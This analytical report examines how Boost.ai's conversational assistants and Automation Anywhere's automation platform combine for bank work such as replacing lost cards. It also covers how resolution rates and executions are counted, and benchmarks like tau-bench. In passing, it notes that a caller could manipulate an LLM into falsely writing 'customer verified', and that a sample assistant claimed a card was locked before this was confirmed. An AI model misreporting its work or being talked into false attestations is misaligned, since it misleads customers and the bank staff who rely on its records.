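| Whether an agent asks an employee for help | The LLM, guided by its written instructions |
| Whether an agent has achieved its goal | The LLM |
| Whether to grant a request at an approval step | A person |
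| Which stored passwords an automation can use | Permissions that administrators set |
| Which web element replaces one that has moved | A conventional algorithm, then AI models if needed, followed by a check |

The table includes two forms of human involvement, which offer different protection. An approval step in the diagram applies to every claim that reaches it. If the insurer requires a manager's approval for payments above €1,000, the process stops there regardless of the agent's confidence. An agent's request for help, by contrast, depends on the LLM detecting that it needs help, so a missing receipt that the LLM overlooks will not prompt a request.

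Fixed rules can also go wrong if a model supplies the facts. If the agent's summary puts a stolen laptop at €900 when the claim was for €9,000, the rule will work as written and the claim will bypass the manager. It is safer to take the amount directly from the claims system and use the agent's summary only as background for the person who reviews the case.

Permissions limit an agent more firmly than instructions do. In a discussion of goal-based agents, Automation Anywhere points out that "you can't prompt your way around missing permissions". An agent without access to the payment system cannot pay a claim, even if a customer asks it to or its prompt is badly written.

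A model may also help design the fixed parts. Mozart Builder, which the company announced in May 2026, turns a plain-language description or an existing document into a plan, prompts people to approve each step and then builds the agents and workflows, according to CoderLegion's *Automation Anywhere Brings Agentic AI Out of the Pilot Phase*. An approved if/else rule gives the same result for the same input every time, so any mistake in it will also repeat. The rules therefore deserve careful review before people approve them.

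### What an "execution" counts

Dina reported that Shukla cited nearly half a billion executions a year. These are runs of software, not customer requests, and one request can produce several of them. For example, one run of the stolen-property agent calls the claim lookup, the police report tool and the policy process once each. If it also calls the tracking tool after each of these, and the agent's run and every call count as executions, one claim produces seven. At that rate, half a billion executions would cover about 71 million claims, and the agent would only have collected the details, with no customers paid yet.

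Some executions are smaller still. One agent the company offers through Amazon's cloud marketplace writes four alternative titles for an article in each run, according to AWS's *AI Agent*.

The count can also understate the work, because a bot that enters 2,000 address changes overnight may do so in one run. Automation Anywhere's tool for measuring returns has one method for tracking successful runs and another for tracking records processed. For customer service, the number of records is closer to what a bank needs to know, though a processed record may be only one part of a request.

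Automation Anywhere and UiPath also count agent runs differently for billing. Automation Anywhere charges for runs of an agent in live use, including those started by a process or another agent, according to its *Licensing model for AI Agents*. It also appears to charge when the system cancels a run on the LLM's recommendation, but not when a run ends in an error or a user cancels it. UiPath counts a run whether it ends in success, failure, cancellation or a timeout, so the two companies' totals may not be comparable. It is unclear whether Shukla's figure of half a billion follows Automation Anywhere's billing rules.

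The figure probably consists mostly of conventional automation. The company's notes for version .37, the last version before goal-based agents, associated 400 million executions with the PRE. If that was also a yearly total, volume had already reached at least four fifths of today's level before those agents arrived. But it may have been a running total over several years, in which case the two figures aren't comparable.

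Automation Anywhere (2026) says its Autonomous Service Desk has fulfilled more than one billion IT service requests. These come from employees who need help with their computers and accounts, so the total is of little use for understanding bank customers. An equivalent count for card replacements or address changes would be much more informative than a count of executions.

### Autonomous IT and Autonomous Finance

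On 20 May 2026 the company launched two packages built on the platform, Autonomous IT and Autonomous Finance. They are meant to save customers from having to design every agent and process themselves. Automation Anywhere (2026) lists their contents as follows.

| | Autonomous IT | Autonomous Finance |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | More than 45 | More than 55 |
| Tasks and processes | More than 70 | More than 100 |
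| Examples of work covered | IT support, security, employee access, cloud costs | Supplier payments, payroll, tax, closing the accounts |

These figures work out to fewer than two tasks per agent, so the agents appear to be fairly narrow specialists, much like those Boost.ai encourages its clients to use.

In the finance package, the parts of the platform would work together to process a supplier's invoice, for example. The invoice's arrival triggers a process in which an AI model reads the supplier's name, the amount and the order number, and a fixed rule compares them with the company's purchase order. If everything matches, a connector or a bot enters the invoice in the accounting system for payment. If the invoice is for twelve chairs and the order was for ten, an agent might look for a later order that explains the difference. If the difference remains unexplained, the process pauses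 for an employee.

The company says organisations "can achieve" over 90% straight-through processing in accounts payable, meaning that more than nine in ten invoices need no human attention. The release names no customer that has reached this level. The measure can also miss some errors, because an invoice that the software pays twice without anyone noticing counts as straight-through both times.

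The release's named example is Oasis Investment, part of the Al Shirawi Group, which centralised finance work across 52 companies with Automation Anywhere's help. Rajat Sood, a programme manager there, credits the platform with giving the group better control and visibility as it grows. This is reasonable evidence that the platform can operate across a large, complicated organisation, but the release gives no before-and-after figures for costs, errors or payment times.

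Both packages come with a customised three-year roadmap, which suggests that "pre-built" describes the starting point more than the finished system. Each customer has to connect and test its own accounting software, approval limits and exceptions. Automation Anywhere's pre-built products also include one for banking and one for customer support, so before the acquisition it was already selling to the kind of department that uses Boost.ai's assistants.

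## How would a customer's request pass from conversation to completed work?

Automation Anywhere gives the example of a bank customer who reports a lost card. In Dina's account, Boost.ai's software answers the customer. Automation Anywhere's platform then blocks and reissues the card across the core banking system and the CRM, texts the customer a reference and records the audit trail. The example doesn't explain how the platform identifies the customer, how it determines which of their cards to block, or what happens if a system is down. These gaps matter because replacing a card can involve several systems and teams, according to PYMNTS's *25% of Card Replacement Calls Point to an AI Opportunity* (2026).

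Google Cloud, which sells a competing tool for building assistants, documents the same job in much more detail than Automation Anywhere's example. Its ready-made component for lost and stolen cards comes with a list of the calls to the bank's systems and the data each one sends and returns.

### Ten steps to a new card

The table divides the example into ten steps. The last column shows what the companies have disclosed, and the two before it are inferred from how such systems usually work.

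| Step | What crosses between the products | What should decide | What the companies have disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognise the request | Nothing yet | A model | Boost.ai's software takes the report |
| 2. Verify identity | To Automation Anywhere: a customer number and proof of identity | A fixed rule | The need for a check, but not which product makes it |
| 3. Find the card | To Boost.ai: the type, last four digits and status of each card | The customer, from a list | Nothing |
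| 4. Apply policy | To Automation Anywhere: the reason, such as "stolen". To Boost.ai: the permitted actions and any fee | A fixed rule | The need for this step, but not which product does it |
| 5. Confirm with the customer | To Automation Anywhere: the card and the action the customer agreed to | The customer | Nothing |
| 6. Block the card | To Boost.ai: the card's new status | A fixed rule | Automation Anywhere does this |
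| 7. Reissue the card | To Automation Anywhere: the confirmed address. To Boost.ai: an order number and delivery date | A fixed rule | Automation Anywhere does this |
| 8. Update the CRM | To Automation Anywhere: a summary of the conversation | A fixed rule, though a model can write the summary | Automation Anywhere does this |
| 9. Notify the customer | To Boost.ai: the reference, for use in the conversation | A fixed rule, with approved wording | Automation Anywhere texts a reference |
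| 10. Log the work | To Automation Anywhere: the conversation's ID number | A fixed rule | Automation Anywhere records the audit trail |

A model is most useful at the start, for matching the customer's words to a request, and later for interpreting replies such as "the blue one". *The Agent Is the Easy Part*, a paper by the consultancy BCG and the Thai banking group SCBX, recommends a similar division, in which the model proposes an action and ordinary code then decides whether to allow it, carries it out, checks the result against a receipt and records it.

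Google's call for locking a card returns only a ticket number for the request, but the assistant in the sample conversation then tells the customer that the card "was locked successfully". A careful bank would check the card's status again and tell the customer it was locked only once the status had changed to "blocked".

Either product could verify the customer's identity. *Combining conversational AI and RPA to reshape the contact center experience* (2020) describes a prototype for requests to postpone loan payments, in which UiPath's bot authenticated the customer, started the request and sent a confirmation email. Boost.ai's product now has ready-made links to authentication services. If Boost.ai's software checks the customer's identity, Automation Anywhere's platform needs proof that it can verify for itself, such as a signed token from the bank's login service that expires after a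 few minutes. A note from an LLM that reads "customer verified" is not enough, because a caller might have persuaded the model to write it.

The policy step should catch requests that look normal individually but suspicious together. For example, a thief who has changed a customer's address may order a new card a week later. A fixed rule can send any card reissue request to an employee if it closely follows an address change.

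Requiring too many checks before blocking a card is also risky, because someone may be using the card in the meantime. In Google's sample, the customer gives five more replies after authentication before the assistant locks the card. One of those replies is a code sent to the customer's mobile, which the customer may be unable to read if the phone was lost with the card.

A bank could reduce this delay by blocking the card in two stages. A related component from Google Cloud offers a choice between a temporary and a permanent lock. The bank could apply a temporary lock after a basic identity check, because it can undo the lock if it was a mistake. It could then require stronger proof of identity before it blocks the card permanently and sends a new one.

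Unlocking a card also needs stronger proof of identity. FiCare Federal Credit Union alleges that callers used stolen data to pass verification at Fiserv, a payments company, and got fraud blocks lifted (Pape, 2026, *Fiserv call center reactivated stolen cards, lawsuit alleges*). An automated system with equally weak checks would let the same callers through, and probably faster.

### How far are the two products already connected?

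The two products have compatible interfaces. According to *Build AI Agents that act, not just answer*, Boost.ai's agents can connect to outside systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use tools in other programs. Automation Anywhere's MCP Inbound feature, which became generally available in version .39 of its platform, lets any agent that follows the standard start an automation, within the permissions that administrators set.

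Automation Anywhere's agents could also send requests to Boost.ai's. *Build AI Agents that act, not just answer* lists support for Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that lets other companies' agents call Boost.ai's. Automation Anywhere added support for A2A in version .38. In principle, an Automation Anywhere agent that finds a delivery address incomplete could ask Boost.ai's assistant to get the missing details from the customer.

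These standards carry the messages, but the bank still has to build the automation that blocks a card and specify what information it needs. With MCP, an LLM typically chooses the tool and fills in the details, so it could select the wrong card. For a permanent block, a fixed script in Boost.ai's software that starts the automation through an ordinary API call would be safer. Another option is Automation Anywhere's Universal Webhook Listener, which starts an automation when another program sends it a message.

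Other companies' products can already start Automation Anywhere's bots. BMC's *Automating tasks by using RPA bots* describes a connector that uses them to reach older systems that lack modern APIs. A connector from Workato, which sells integration software, can start a bot with input data and request a callback message when the run ends.

Boost.ai's best-documented link to RPA, however, is with Automation Anywhere's rival UiPath. *Boost.ai's self-learning virtual agents now available on the UiPath Marketplace* (2021) announced a connector the two companies had developed together. The assistant collects the customer's details and sends them to a queue in UiPath, where a bot picks up the work. The assistant then passes the confirmation to the customer. This is essentially the lost-card design, five years before the acquisition. It is unclear how many customers used the connector. UiPath's marketplace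 lists it as compatible with versions 19.10 to 21.4 of UiPath's Studio software, so a bank with a newer version would have to check that it still works.

No comparable connector between Boost.ai and Automation Anywhere is known to have existed before the acquisition. *Stronger Together*, Boost.ai's 2024 guide for technology partners, quotes a UiPath director and doesn't mention Automation Anywhere. Boost.ai also held a webinar with UiPath in March 2024, *Extending the power of virtual agents with RPA*. A customer may still have built a private link, since Boost.ai's API connector would have allowed it.

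Automation Anywhere had approached the same problem from the automation side in October 2021, when it introduced a product for contact centres that connected CRM systems, payment histories and authentication systems. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that the product would help virtual agents solve customers' problems as well as answer simple questions.

When the acquisition closed, a bank's developers could probably connect the two products through standard interfaces. It is unclear whether the companies had also built a shared log, a single set of permissions or a ready-made process for lost cards. For banks that want a ready-made process, Gradient Labs' *Freeze and replace a lost card* advertises a single AI agent that checks the customer's identity, freezes the card and orders a replacement.

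Forrester's *The AI Orchestration Layer In Banking Is The New Battleground* predicts that many banks will rely on orchestration built into their CRM, digital banking or contact-centre software. Such a bank might have another company's orchestrator between Boost.ai's assistant and Automation Anywhere's bots, which would add a handover and another log to check.

### What if the bank blocks the card but the reissue fails?

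Suppose the bank has blocked a customer's card, and the request for a new one then times out. The timeout doesn't show whether the card system never received the request or received it and failed to reply. The customer may therefore get two cards if the software tries again, or none if it gives up.

The usual solution is to give the request a unique number and send the same number with each retry. A card system designed for this recognises the number and returns the original result instead of ordering another card. Programmers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Blocking a card is normally idempotent even without a request number.

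The listed inputs for Google's reissue call don't include such a number. But Google's card lookup returns whether the bank has already reissued the card and whether the new one is in the post, so the software can check before it tries again. A bot that works through an old program's screens would have to check by opening the card's record and looking for a replacement order.

The customer may also start the request again. In another of Google's sample conversations, the customer chooses a card that is already permanently locked, and the assistant immediately offers a new one. Without a check for an existing lock, the software might try to block the card again, get an error and never issue the replacement.

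If the reissue fails after the lost card is blocked, the bank should leave the block in place and finish the reissue later. Software that changes several systems often responds to a failure by undoing the earlier steps, but unblocking the card would help whoever found it. The bank can correct a wrong CRM entry or cancel a card sent to the wrong address, but it cannot unsend a text message. So the text should come after the reissue and mention a new card only if the card system has returned an order number.

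If the Mozart Orchestrator updates the CRM while the reissue is still running, the CRM may also show a replacement that nobody ordered. An employee who relies on that entry will give the customer the wrong answer.

Reissuing a card can take longer than the conversation, because the bot may have to wait for a free computer or the card system may process orders only overnight. A callback or queue lets the assistant end the conversation before the order is placed. The assistant can confirm straight away that the old card is blocked and promise a text once the bank has ordered the new one. Someone also has to set a deadline, such as the next morning, after which an unfinished order goes to an employee.

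When Boost.ai's software hands a conversation to an employee, the transcript it passes on does not show what happened in the systems behind the conversation. Google's component gives a reason for each failed conversation, such as a customer who asked for a person or a bank system that could not be reached, but its listed outputs don't include the ticket number for the card lock. An employee who takes over after a failed reissue would have to look up whether the card is blocked.

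A more useful record would combine both histories. It might read:

- 14:02: customer verified by one-time code
- 14:05: card blocked, status confirmed in the core banking system
- 14:06: new card requested, no reply
- 14:08: second attempt with the same request number, no reply
- 14:09: customer told that the card is blocked and that a text will confirm the new one

With this record, the employee knows to check for an existing order first and doesn't need to question the customer again. The record also works if the failure is discovered hours later, when there is no live conversation to transfer.

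It is unclear whether the combined product will create such a record automatically. A bank could assemble one itself if both products log the same request number. According to the entry for Automation Anywhere's main product on the UK government's Digital Marketplace, administrators can export audit logs and execution history in standard formats. The entry describes this export for customers leaving at the end of a contract, so a bank should ask whether it can get the same data continuously.

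### How failures add up over several steps

A process with many reliable steps can still fail fairly often. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, regardless of whether the others succeed, the whole process succeeds with probability pⁿ. The table gives the results for some hypothetical success rates.

| Success rate of each step | 4 steps | 8 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 92% | 85% | 82% |
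| 99% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 99.0% |

An early temporary lock needs only four steps: recognise the request, verify identity, find the card and lock it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, 96% of customers would have a locked card, though only 90% would get through all ten steps without a failure. That is a good reason to lock a lost card first and deal with the paperwork afterwards.

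Retries can improve these figures greatly. If every failure is temporary and a second attempt also has a 99% chance of success, each step's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, and all eight steps succeed more than 99.9% of the time. But retrying cannot fix permanent failures, such as when the card system rejects the customer's foreign address. If half the failures are permanent, the eight-step success rate rises only from 92% to about 96%.

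Checks detect failures rather than prevent them, so the software can retry or pass the case to an employee. Out of 1,000 requests with eight steps that each succeed 99% of the time, about 77 would fail. If a final check caught nine in ten of those, around 69 would go to a retry or an employee, and about 8 customers would wrongly believe that their requests had been completed.

In practice, failures are often not independent. If the core banking system goes down, the software cannot find the card, block it or reissue it. Such shared failures may make the overall success rate higher than the formula's result. Suppose each of eight steps would fail on 1% of requests. The overall success rate is then between 92%, if no request has more than one failure, and 99%, if the same requests fail at every step. The formula's result is close to the lower end of that range.

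The disadvantage is that retries help less, because a second attempt ten seconds later will probably hit the same outage. Hundreds of customers may then need an employee within the same hour, so a bank has to plan staffing for the worst hour as well as for the average failure rate.

An early mistake can also go undetected through every later step. If the customer lost their debit card but the software picks their credit card, it can block the credit card, order a replacement, update the CRM, send the text and log it all without triggering an error, while the lost debit card still works. The confirmation in step 5 should therefore include the card's type and last four digits, instead of only asking "Shall I block your card?"

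## How often do such systems finish what a customer asks for?

Dina's report includes Automation Anywhere's claim that Boost.ai resolves over 90% of requests, but doesn't define "resolves" or give a sample size or period. The closest thing to a definition is on Boost.ai's page about Nordea, *Nordic banking leader employs comprehensive conversational AI strategy to scale customer service*. It gives the bank's Finnish assistant an "in-scope resolution rate" of 95% and describes this as the share of conversations marked as solved. "In scope" presumably covers the questions the assistant is meant to answer. If so, questions on topics that nobody has added to the assistant don't lower the rate.

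The same page has a broader figure for Norway, where the assistant holds about 50,000 conversations a month with private customers and handles about half of them without an employee. Boost.ai claims that Nordea's customer-facing assistants solve more than 90% of in-scope conversations. If that rate applies to Norway, and if no solved conversation involved an employee, at most about 56% of the Norwegian conversations were in scope.

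It is unclear who or what marks a conversation as solved. In Sweden, the in-scope rate is 91% for private customers, but a Nordea manager there says "over 50%" of customers report getting the help they needed. Both figures could be right, because the customers' answers may also cover out-of-scope questions and annoyed customers may be more likely to give feedback.

A conversation can also count as solved when the customer does the work. When a Nordea customer forgets a PIN, the assistant lists the customer's cards, and clicking on one opens the page in the bank's app where the customer can find or reset the PIN. This is good service, but the assistant hasn't completed anything in the bank's systems.

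The 90% claim is older than Boost.ai's use of LLMs. The company's entry in the UK government marketplace, *Conversational AI powered Virtual Agents (intelligent chatbots), Voice and IVR*, gives the same rate without defining it. The entry lists a security certificate as expected by July 2022, so it was probably written in the first half of that year. At that time the figure could only have described the older, intent-based product.

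Boost.ai has changed much of its software since then, but the advertised rate is the same, possibly because an in-scope rate can stay at 90% while the scope grows. The assistant at Michigan State University Federal Credit Union (MSUFCU), a US savings and loan cooperative, covered about 650 intents at the end of 2022 and about 4,000 in early 2025. A bank would learn more about the product's progress from the growth in scope than from the resolution rate.

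### When the customer stops replying

Many customers read an answer and leave without comment, and a supplier has to decide how to count them. Jovanović's *The AI resolution rate gap* shows how much this decision matters, using 29,003 conversations that Outlearn, a supplier of AI customer support, handled between October 2025 and August 2026.

| Outcome | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The AI closed the conversation without a human | 13,299 | 45.9% |
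| The AI passed the conversation to a human | 1,662 | 5.7% |
| The customer left, or stopped after a quick answer | 14,042 | 48.4% |

Outlearn's official resolution rate is 45.9%. If the company counted every silent customer as satisfied, the rate would be 94.3%. The true rate is probably between the two, because some of those customers got what they needed and others gave up. Outlearn benefits from making its competitors' figures look inflated, but its arithmetic is sound, and it shows that a supplier can double its resolution rate without improving its software.

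Jovanović also checked the public pages of twelve other suppliers, not including Boost.ai, in September 2026. Ten published a resolution rate. Three of those defined it, and none gave the number of conversations it was based on.

Some suppliers use stricter measures. Ada, which sells customer service agents, distinguishes its automated resolution rate from the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a handover to a human. Ada uses an AI model to judge whether the agent dealt with the customer's reason for writing. This should catch some useless replies, though the model can make mistakes. Zendesk, which makes customer service software, has a category for conversations handled by AI that excludes any with an attempted handover. Zendesk warns in its documentation that the category can still include conversations in which people dropped out or were unhappy, and it advises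 its clients to read them.

A customer who gives up on the chat and phones the bank may therefore count as a success in the chat figures. The bank can detect this if it records the same customer number in both channels. For example, it could count a chat as resolved only if the customer doesn't contact the bank about the same matter within seven days.

### From 90% of chats to a share of all contacts

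Even an accurate resolution rate for the assistant is a poor measure of how much of a bank's total workload it handles. Fin's *Automation Rate*, a glossary entry from another supplier of customer service agents, calculates the share of all contacts that the AI resolves by multiplying the share that involve the AI by the share of those that it resolves.

The table applies this idea to an invented bank that receives 100,000 contacts a month, mostly by telephone. Every chat starts with the assistant.

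| | Contacts per month | Share of all contacts |
|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 100,000 | 100% |
| Chats with the assistant | 30,000 | 30% |
| Chats on topics in scope | 18,000 | 18% |
| In-scope chats marked as solved (90%) | 16,200 | 16% |
| Solved chats in which software changed a record | 2,000 | 2% |

This bank could truthfully advertise a 90% resolution rate, although its assistant settles fewer than one in six contacts. The last row matters most for the acquisition because it covers the requests for which the assistant needs access to the core banking system or the CRM. Many customers only want an answer, so the 2% isn't necessarily a failure.

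In 2021, the Boost.ai assistant at DNB, Norway's largest bank, automated 55% of chats but only 20% of all customer service requests, including those by phone and email, according to Boost.ai's page *How DNB automated 20% of all customer service traffic*. These figures imply that chats made up about 36% of requests. Boost.ai updated the page in March 2026, but its dated results are from 2021 or earlier.

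SpareBank 1 Østlandet is a savings bank with over 496,000 customers. By June 2025, its assistant received 28% of all inquiries and had an automation rate of 41%, according to *How SpareBank 1 Østlandet is writing the playbook for GenAI adoption*. If the 41% applies to the inquiries the assistant received, the assistant settled about 11% of the bank's total. The telephone still accounted for 40% of inquiries.

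The bank was an early user of Boost.ai's Generative Action, which lets an LLM write some of the replies. In the first six months or so, about 6,800 of roughly 85,000 conversations (8%) used an LLM. The results therefore mostly reflect the older, predefined replies, and are weak evidence of how an assistant would perform if an LLM led most of its conversations.

### Results at other named customers

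MSUFCU reports some of the highest figures. *Meet 'Fran,' the MSUFCU AI agent handling over 20,000 requests per month* gives the assistant's resolution rate as 98%, up from 81.1% when it relaunched in September 2021. The credit union also says 75% of member conversations end with the assistant. The gap again suggests the higher figure leaves out some conversations.

| Customer | Resolution rate | Share of chats or conversations automated | Share of all contacts automated |
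|---|---|---|---|
| Nordea | 91–95% in scope (Sweden and Finland) | About 50% (Norway) | Not published |
| DNB | Not published | 50–60% | 20–22% |
| SpareBank 1 Østlandet | Not published | 41% | About 11% (calculated) |
| MSUFCU | 98% | 75% | Not published |

The middle column is probably the best guide to what a new customer can expect, and it fits the 40% minimum that Boost.ai guarantees.

Logged-in members can also use MSUFCU's assistant to move money between accounts and to lock or unlock a credit card, including at midnight when no employee is available. This is good evidence that Boost.ai's software could already change records before the acquisition. But the credit union doesn't publish how many of these transactions the assistant attempts or how many fail.

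The credit union's claim that the assistant did the work of about 55 full-time employees in 2024 is harder to believe. In January and February 2025, the assistant received just over 40,000 messages, or about 17 per working day for each of those employees. A conversation usually contains several messages, so a real employee could handle far more. The estimate may include other work, such as the roughly 15,000 questions a month that a separate assistant answers for the credit union's own staff, but adding those raises the daily figure to only about 30 per employee.

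MSUFCU has not laid anyone off because of the assistant. It considers the assistant's capacity when deciding how soon to fill vacancies, and has set up a department to improve the software. DNB had 15 full-time employees training its assistants. Any estimate of savings should subtract those salaries.

A chat assistant can handle a small share of a company's customer contacts, as it does at Atlanticus, a US company that provides credit services to banks and retailers. Boost.ai reports, in a summary on the page *US credit union automates up to 15,000 internal interactions per month*, that its assistant there has a 62% automation rate and handles over 159,000 interactions a month. A presentation by the software supplier livepro (2025) lists Atlanticus's monthly volumes across its channels, including 85,000 chats, 55% of them through a virtual agent, and 1.3 million calls to an automated phone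 menu. The phone menu fully served 79% of callers.

The virtual agent therefore took part in about 47,000 chats, while the phone menu finished about a million calls. Most of those callers probably wanted something simple, such as their balance. As the comparison shows, a company may already have automated much of the easy work before it buys an AI agent. It is unclear whether Boost.ai supplied the virtual agent in the livepro figures, or why Boost.ai's total for Atlanticus is more than three times as high. Boost.ai may also count telephone conversations, or use may have grown.

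There is less evidence from insurers. *boost.ai B2B Case Studies & Customer Successes*, a third-party list of the company's customer stories, reports that Ageas resolved 77% of frequently asked questions at first contact. That figure covers only common questions, so it doesn't show how many insurance claims the software settled.

Boost.ai's rates don't look unusual beside another supplier's. The US lender Avant says that supplier's voice agent completes about 62% of customer calls without a transfer and scores 4.6 out of 5 in surveys after the call. The 62% is a containment rate, so it includes any callers who hung up in frustration, and those callers are unlikely to have taken the survey.

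Published customer stories are a biased sample, because suppliers write them about projects that worked. Stalled projects do show up in Boost.ai's own survey of European banks, insurers and other financial firms. *41% of BFSI Organisations Have AI Pilots That Have Never Reached Production* (2026) reports that 41% of these firms had pilots that never went live and only 4% had reached full scale. The survey covers AI in general, so it doesn't show how often Boost.ai's own projects stall. Boost.ai also has an interest in the result, since it sells help with getting pilots into production.

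### Automation Anywhere's own figures

Automation Anywhere has results from its customers' IT help desks and from its own support department. In *AI Agents Force Rethink of SaaS Pricing and Improve Customer Experiences*, the company reports that its agents resolve more than 80% of employees' IT support requests on average. It analysed millions of requests and tickets at more than 70 organisations.

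The sample is large, but the company didn't explain in its release how it chose the 70 organisations or what it counted as resolved. If all 70 were among its roughly 4,000 customers, they made up less than 2% of them. Results may also have varied widely between organisations. If half reached 95% and the other half 65%, the average would be 80%, and a new customer would want to know which half it resembled. There was no comparison group of similar organisations without the agents, so some of the reported 50% fall in call volumes could have other causes.

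IT requests are also easier to automate than many banking requests. An employee who needs a password reset has an account in the company's directory, and a mistake is usually easy to correct. A bank customer who reports a stolen card may be locked out of the app, and a mistake could help a thief.

The results from the company's own support department are closer to customer service, but the resolution rate is far below 80% or 90%. Automation Anywhere (2025) says AI fully resolved 32% of technical support cases, and did so 83% faster than human agents. That rate may be respectable, since technical cases are often difficult.

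The speed comparison is probably unfair to the employees. The AI most likely resolved the easier cases and left the harder ones to employees, who then looked slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, employees need 10 hours for an average case but only 2 hours for an easy one, and the AI resolves easy cases in 1.7 hours. The AI is 83% faster than the employees' average, but only 15% faster on easy cases. A fair test would assign similar cases to the AI and to employees at random.

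The release also reports that escalations fell by more than 69% and that customer satisfaction stayed high at 9.4, presumably out of 10. These results suggest that service didn't get worse. But the department changed its customer portal, knowledge base and use of AI in the same project, so it is hard to say how much the agents contributed.

### A test that checks the records

*τ-bench* (tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an AI agent changes the right record in the right way, which none of these figures shows. The benchmark simulates conversations between the agent and a customer played by an LLM. The agent gets company rules and tools for looking up and changing records. In the retail part, a customer might ask to exchange an item, and the agent has to find the order, check the exchange against the rules and make the change.

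The benchmark scores each conversation by comparing the database afterward with the state it should be in. The score doesn't depend on whether the customer is silent or polite, or on whether the agent claims to have made the exchange.

The benchmark's retail part has 500 simulated customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, according to *CAST* (2026), which uses the benchmark to evaluate a training method. Seven of the agent's 15 tools can change data. Another part covers airline bookings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the benchmark as well suited to measuring reliability because it exposes typical customer service failures: wrong information, broken rules, unfinished transactions and misunderstood requests.

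Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. To estimate it, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and average the result over all tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the formula gives the share of possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, the results are:

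| k | Calculation | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 / 8 | 75% |
| 2 | 15 / 28 | 54% |
| 4 | 15 / 70 | 21% |
| 8 | 0 / 1 | 0% |

This matters to a bank because thousands of customers make the same request. An agent that blocks the right card for six customers out of eight has a decent average but isn't fit for the job. This calculation repeats the whole request, unlike the earlier one about chained steps.

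The measure also distinguishes between two kinds of agent with the same average. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 60% on a single attempt, and so does an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task. If all eight of eight attempts must succeed, the first still scores 60%, while the second falls to under 2%. The first is much easier to use safely because the bank can find the tasks that fail and send them to employees, whereas no type of request is safe to automate with the second.

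In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 score in retail was below 25%. Models have improved a lot since then, so a bank should ask for a current score for the exact model it would use.

Later versions of the benchmark made the conversations more realistic. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that τ²-bench added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer, as well as the agent, can make changes. This resembles technical support, where a caller may have to restart a router while the agent waits. Another version, τ-trait, varies the simulated customer's personality and adds telecom and telehealth tasks.

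*On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) repeats the criticisms that the simulated customers may not be as unpredictable as real people and that the original benchmark covers few kinds of business. Comparing databases also cannot show whether the agent checked the customer's identity before making the right change, so an agent that skipped this step could still pass, which matters especially to banks.

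CRMArena-Pro, which Salesforce researchers published in 2025, is closer to office work because it tests agents on sales and service tasks in a simulated CRM. The best agents completed about 58% of tasks when they received all the information at once, but only about 35% when they had to ask follow-up questions. The agents also showed almost no awareness of confidentiality unless their instructions mentioned it. These scores are out of date too, but the drop when agents have to ask questions is still worth testing for, because customers rarely give all the details in their first message.

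Both benchmarks are independent of Automation Anywhere and Boost.ai, but they come from companies that sell customer service agents. Yao and colleagues worked at Sierra, which Automation Anywhere now considers a competitor.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Boost.ai's and Automation Anywhere's products working together. The deal closed only in November 2026, so there has been little time to run one. General scores for LLMs are a poor substitute, because the combined product could use fixed scripts for sensitive steps such as blocking a card. It might do better than a benchmark agent that chooses every step itself, or worse if a bot fails on an old system's screen. A bank could still use the benchmark method by running each type of request eight times on a test copy of its systems and checking the records afterwards.

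### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Two well-known companies made staffing decisions based on their AI systems' results and later changed those decisions. Neither case is known to involve Boost.ai or Automation Anywhere.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of its customer service chats and, by Klarna's estimate, the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. The fall in repeat inquiries is the most convincing of these figures, because customers whose problems aren't solved tend to contact the company again.

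In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept the assistant. The assistant may well have handled most simple chats properly while customers with harder problems had too few people to turn to, a difference that an average satisfaction score can easily obscure.

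In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the employees keep them.

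The bank's own number should have raised doubts. A fall of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 calls for each of the 45 jobs, or nine per working day. If an employee can take 40 calls a day, the reduction would save the work of about ten people. It would save even less if the bot had taken the simple calls and left the longer ones.

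## What must a bank or insurer settle before software acts on accounts?

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank could reverse their staffing decisions, but a wrong change to a customer's account can be harder to undo. An assistant that quotes the wrong transfer fee may cause a customer to pay a few euros more than expected. If it sends the transfer to the wrong account, the bank has to ask the recipient to return the money.

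Mistakes that move no money can also be serious. If the software blocks a traveller's only card by mistake, the traveller may be unable to pay for a hotel. If it reads out a customer's recent purchases to the wrong caller, the bank cannot undo the disclosure. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, normally requires a bank to report such a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

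The acceptable error rate therefore depends on the action. At the hypothetical bank in the previous section, software changed 2,000 records a month. An error rate of 0.5% would mean ten wrong changes a month. The bank could probably tolerate ten misspelt street names, but not ten payments to the wrong people.

### Telling customers that they are talking to AI

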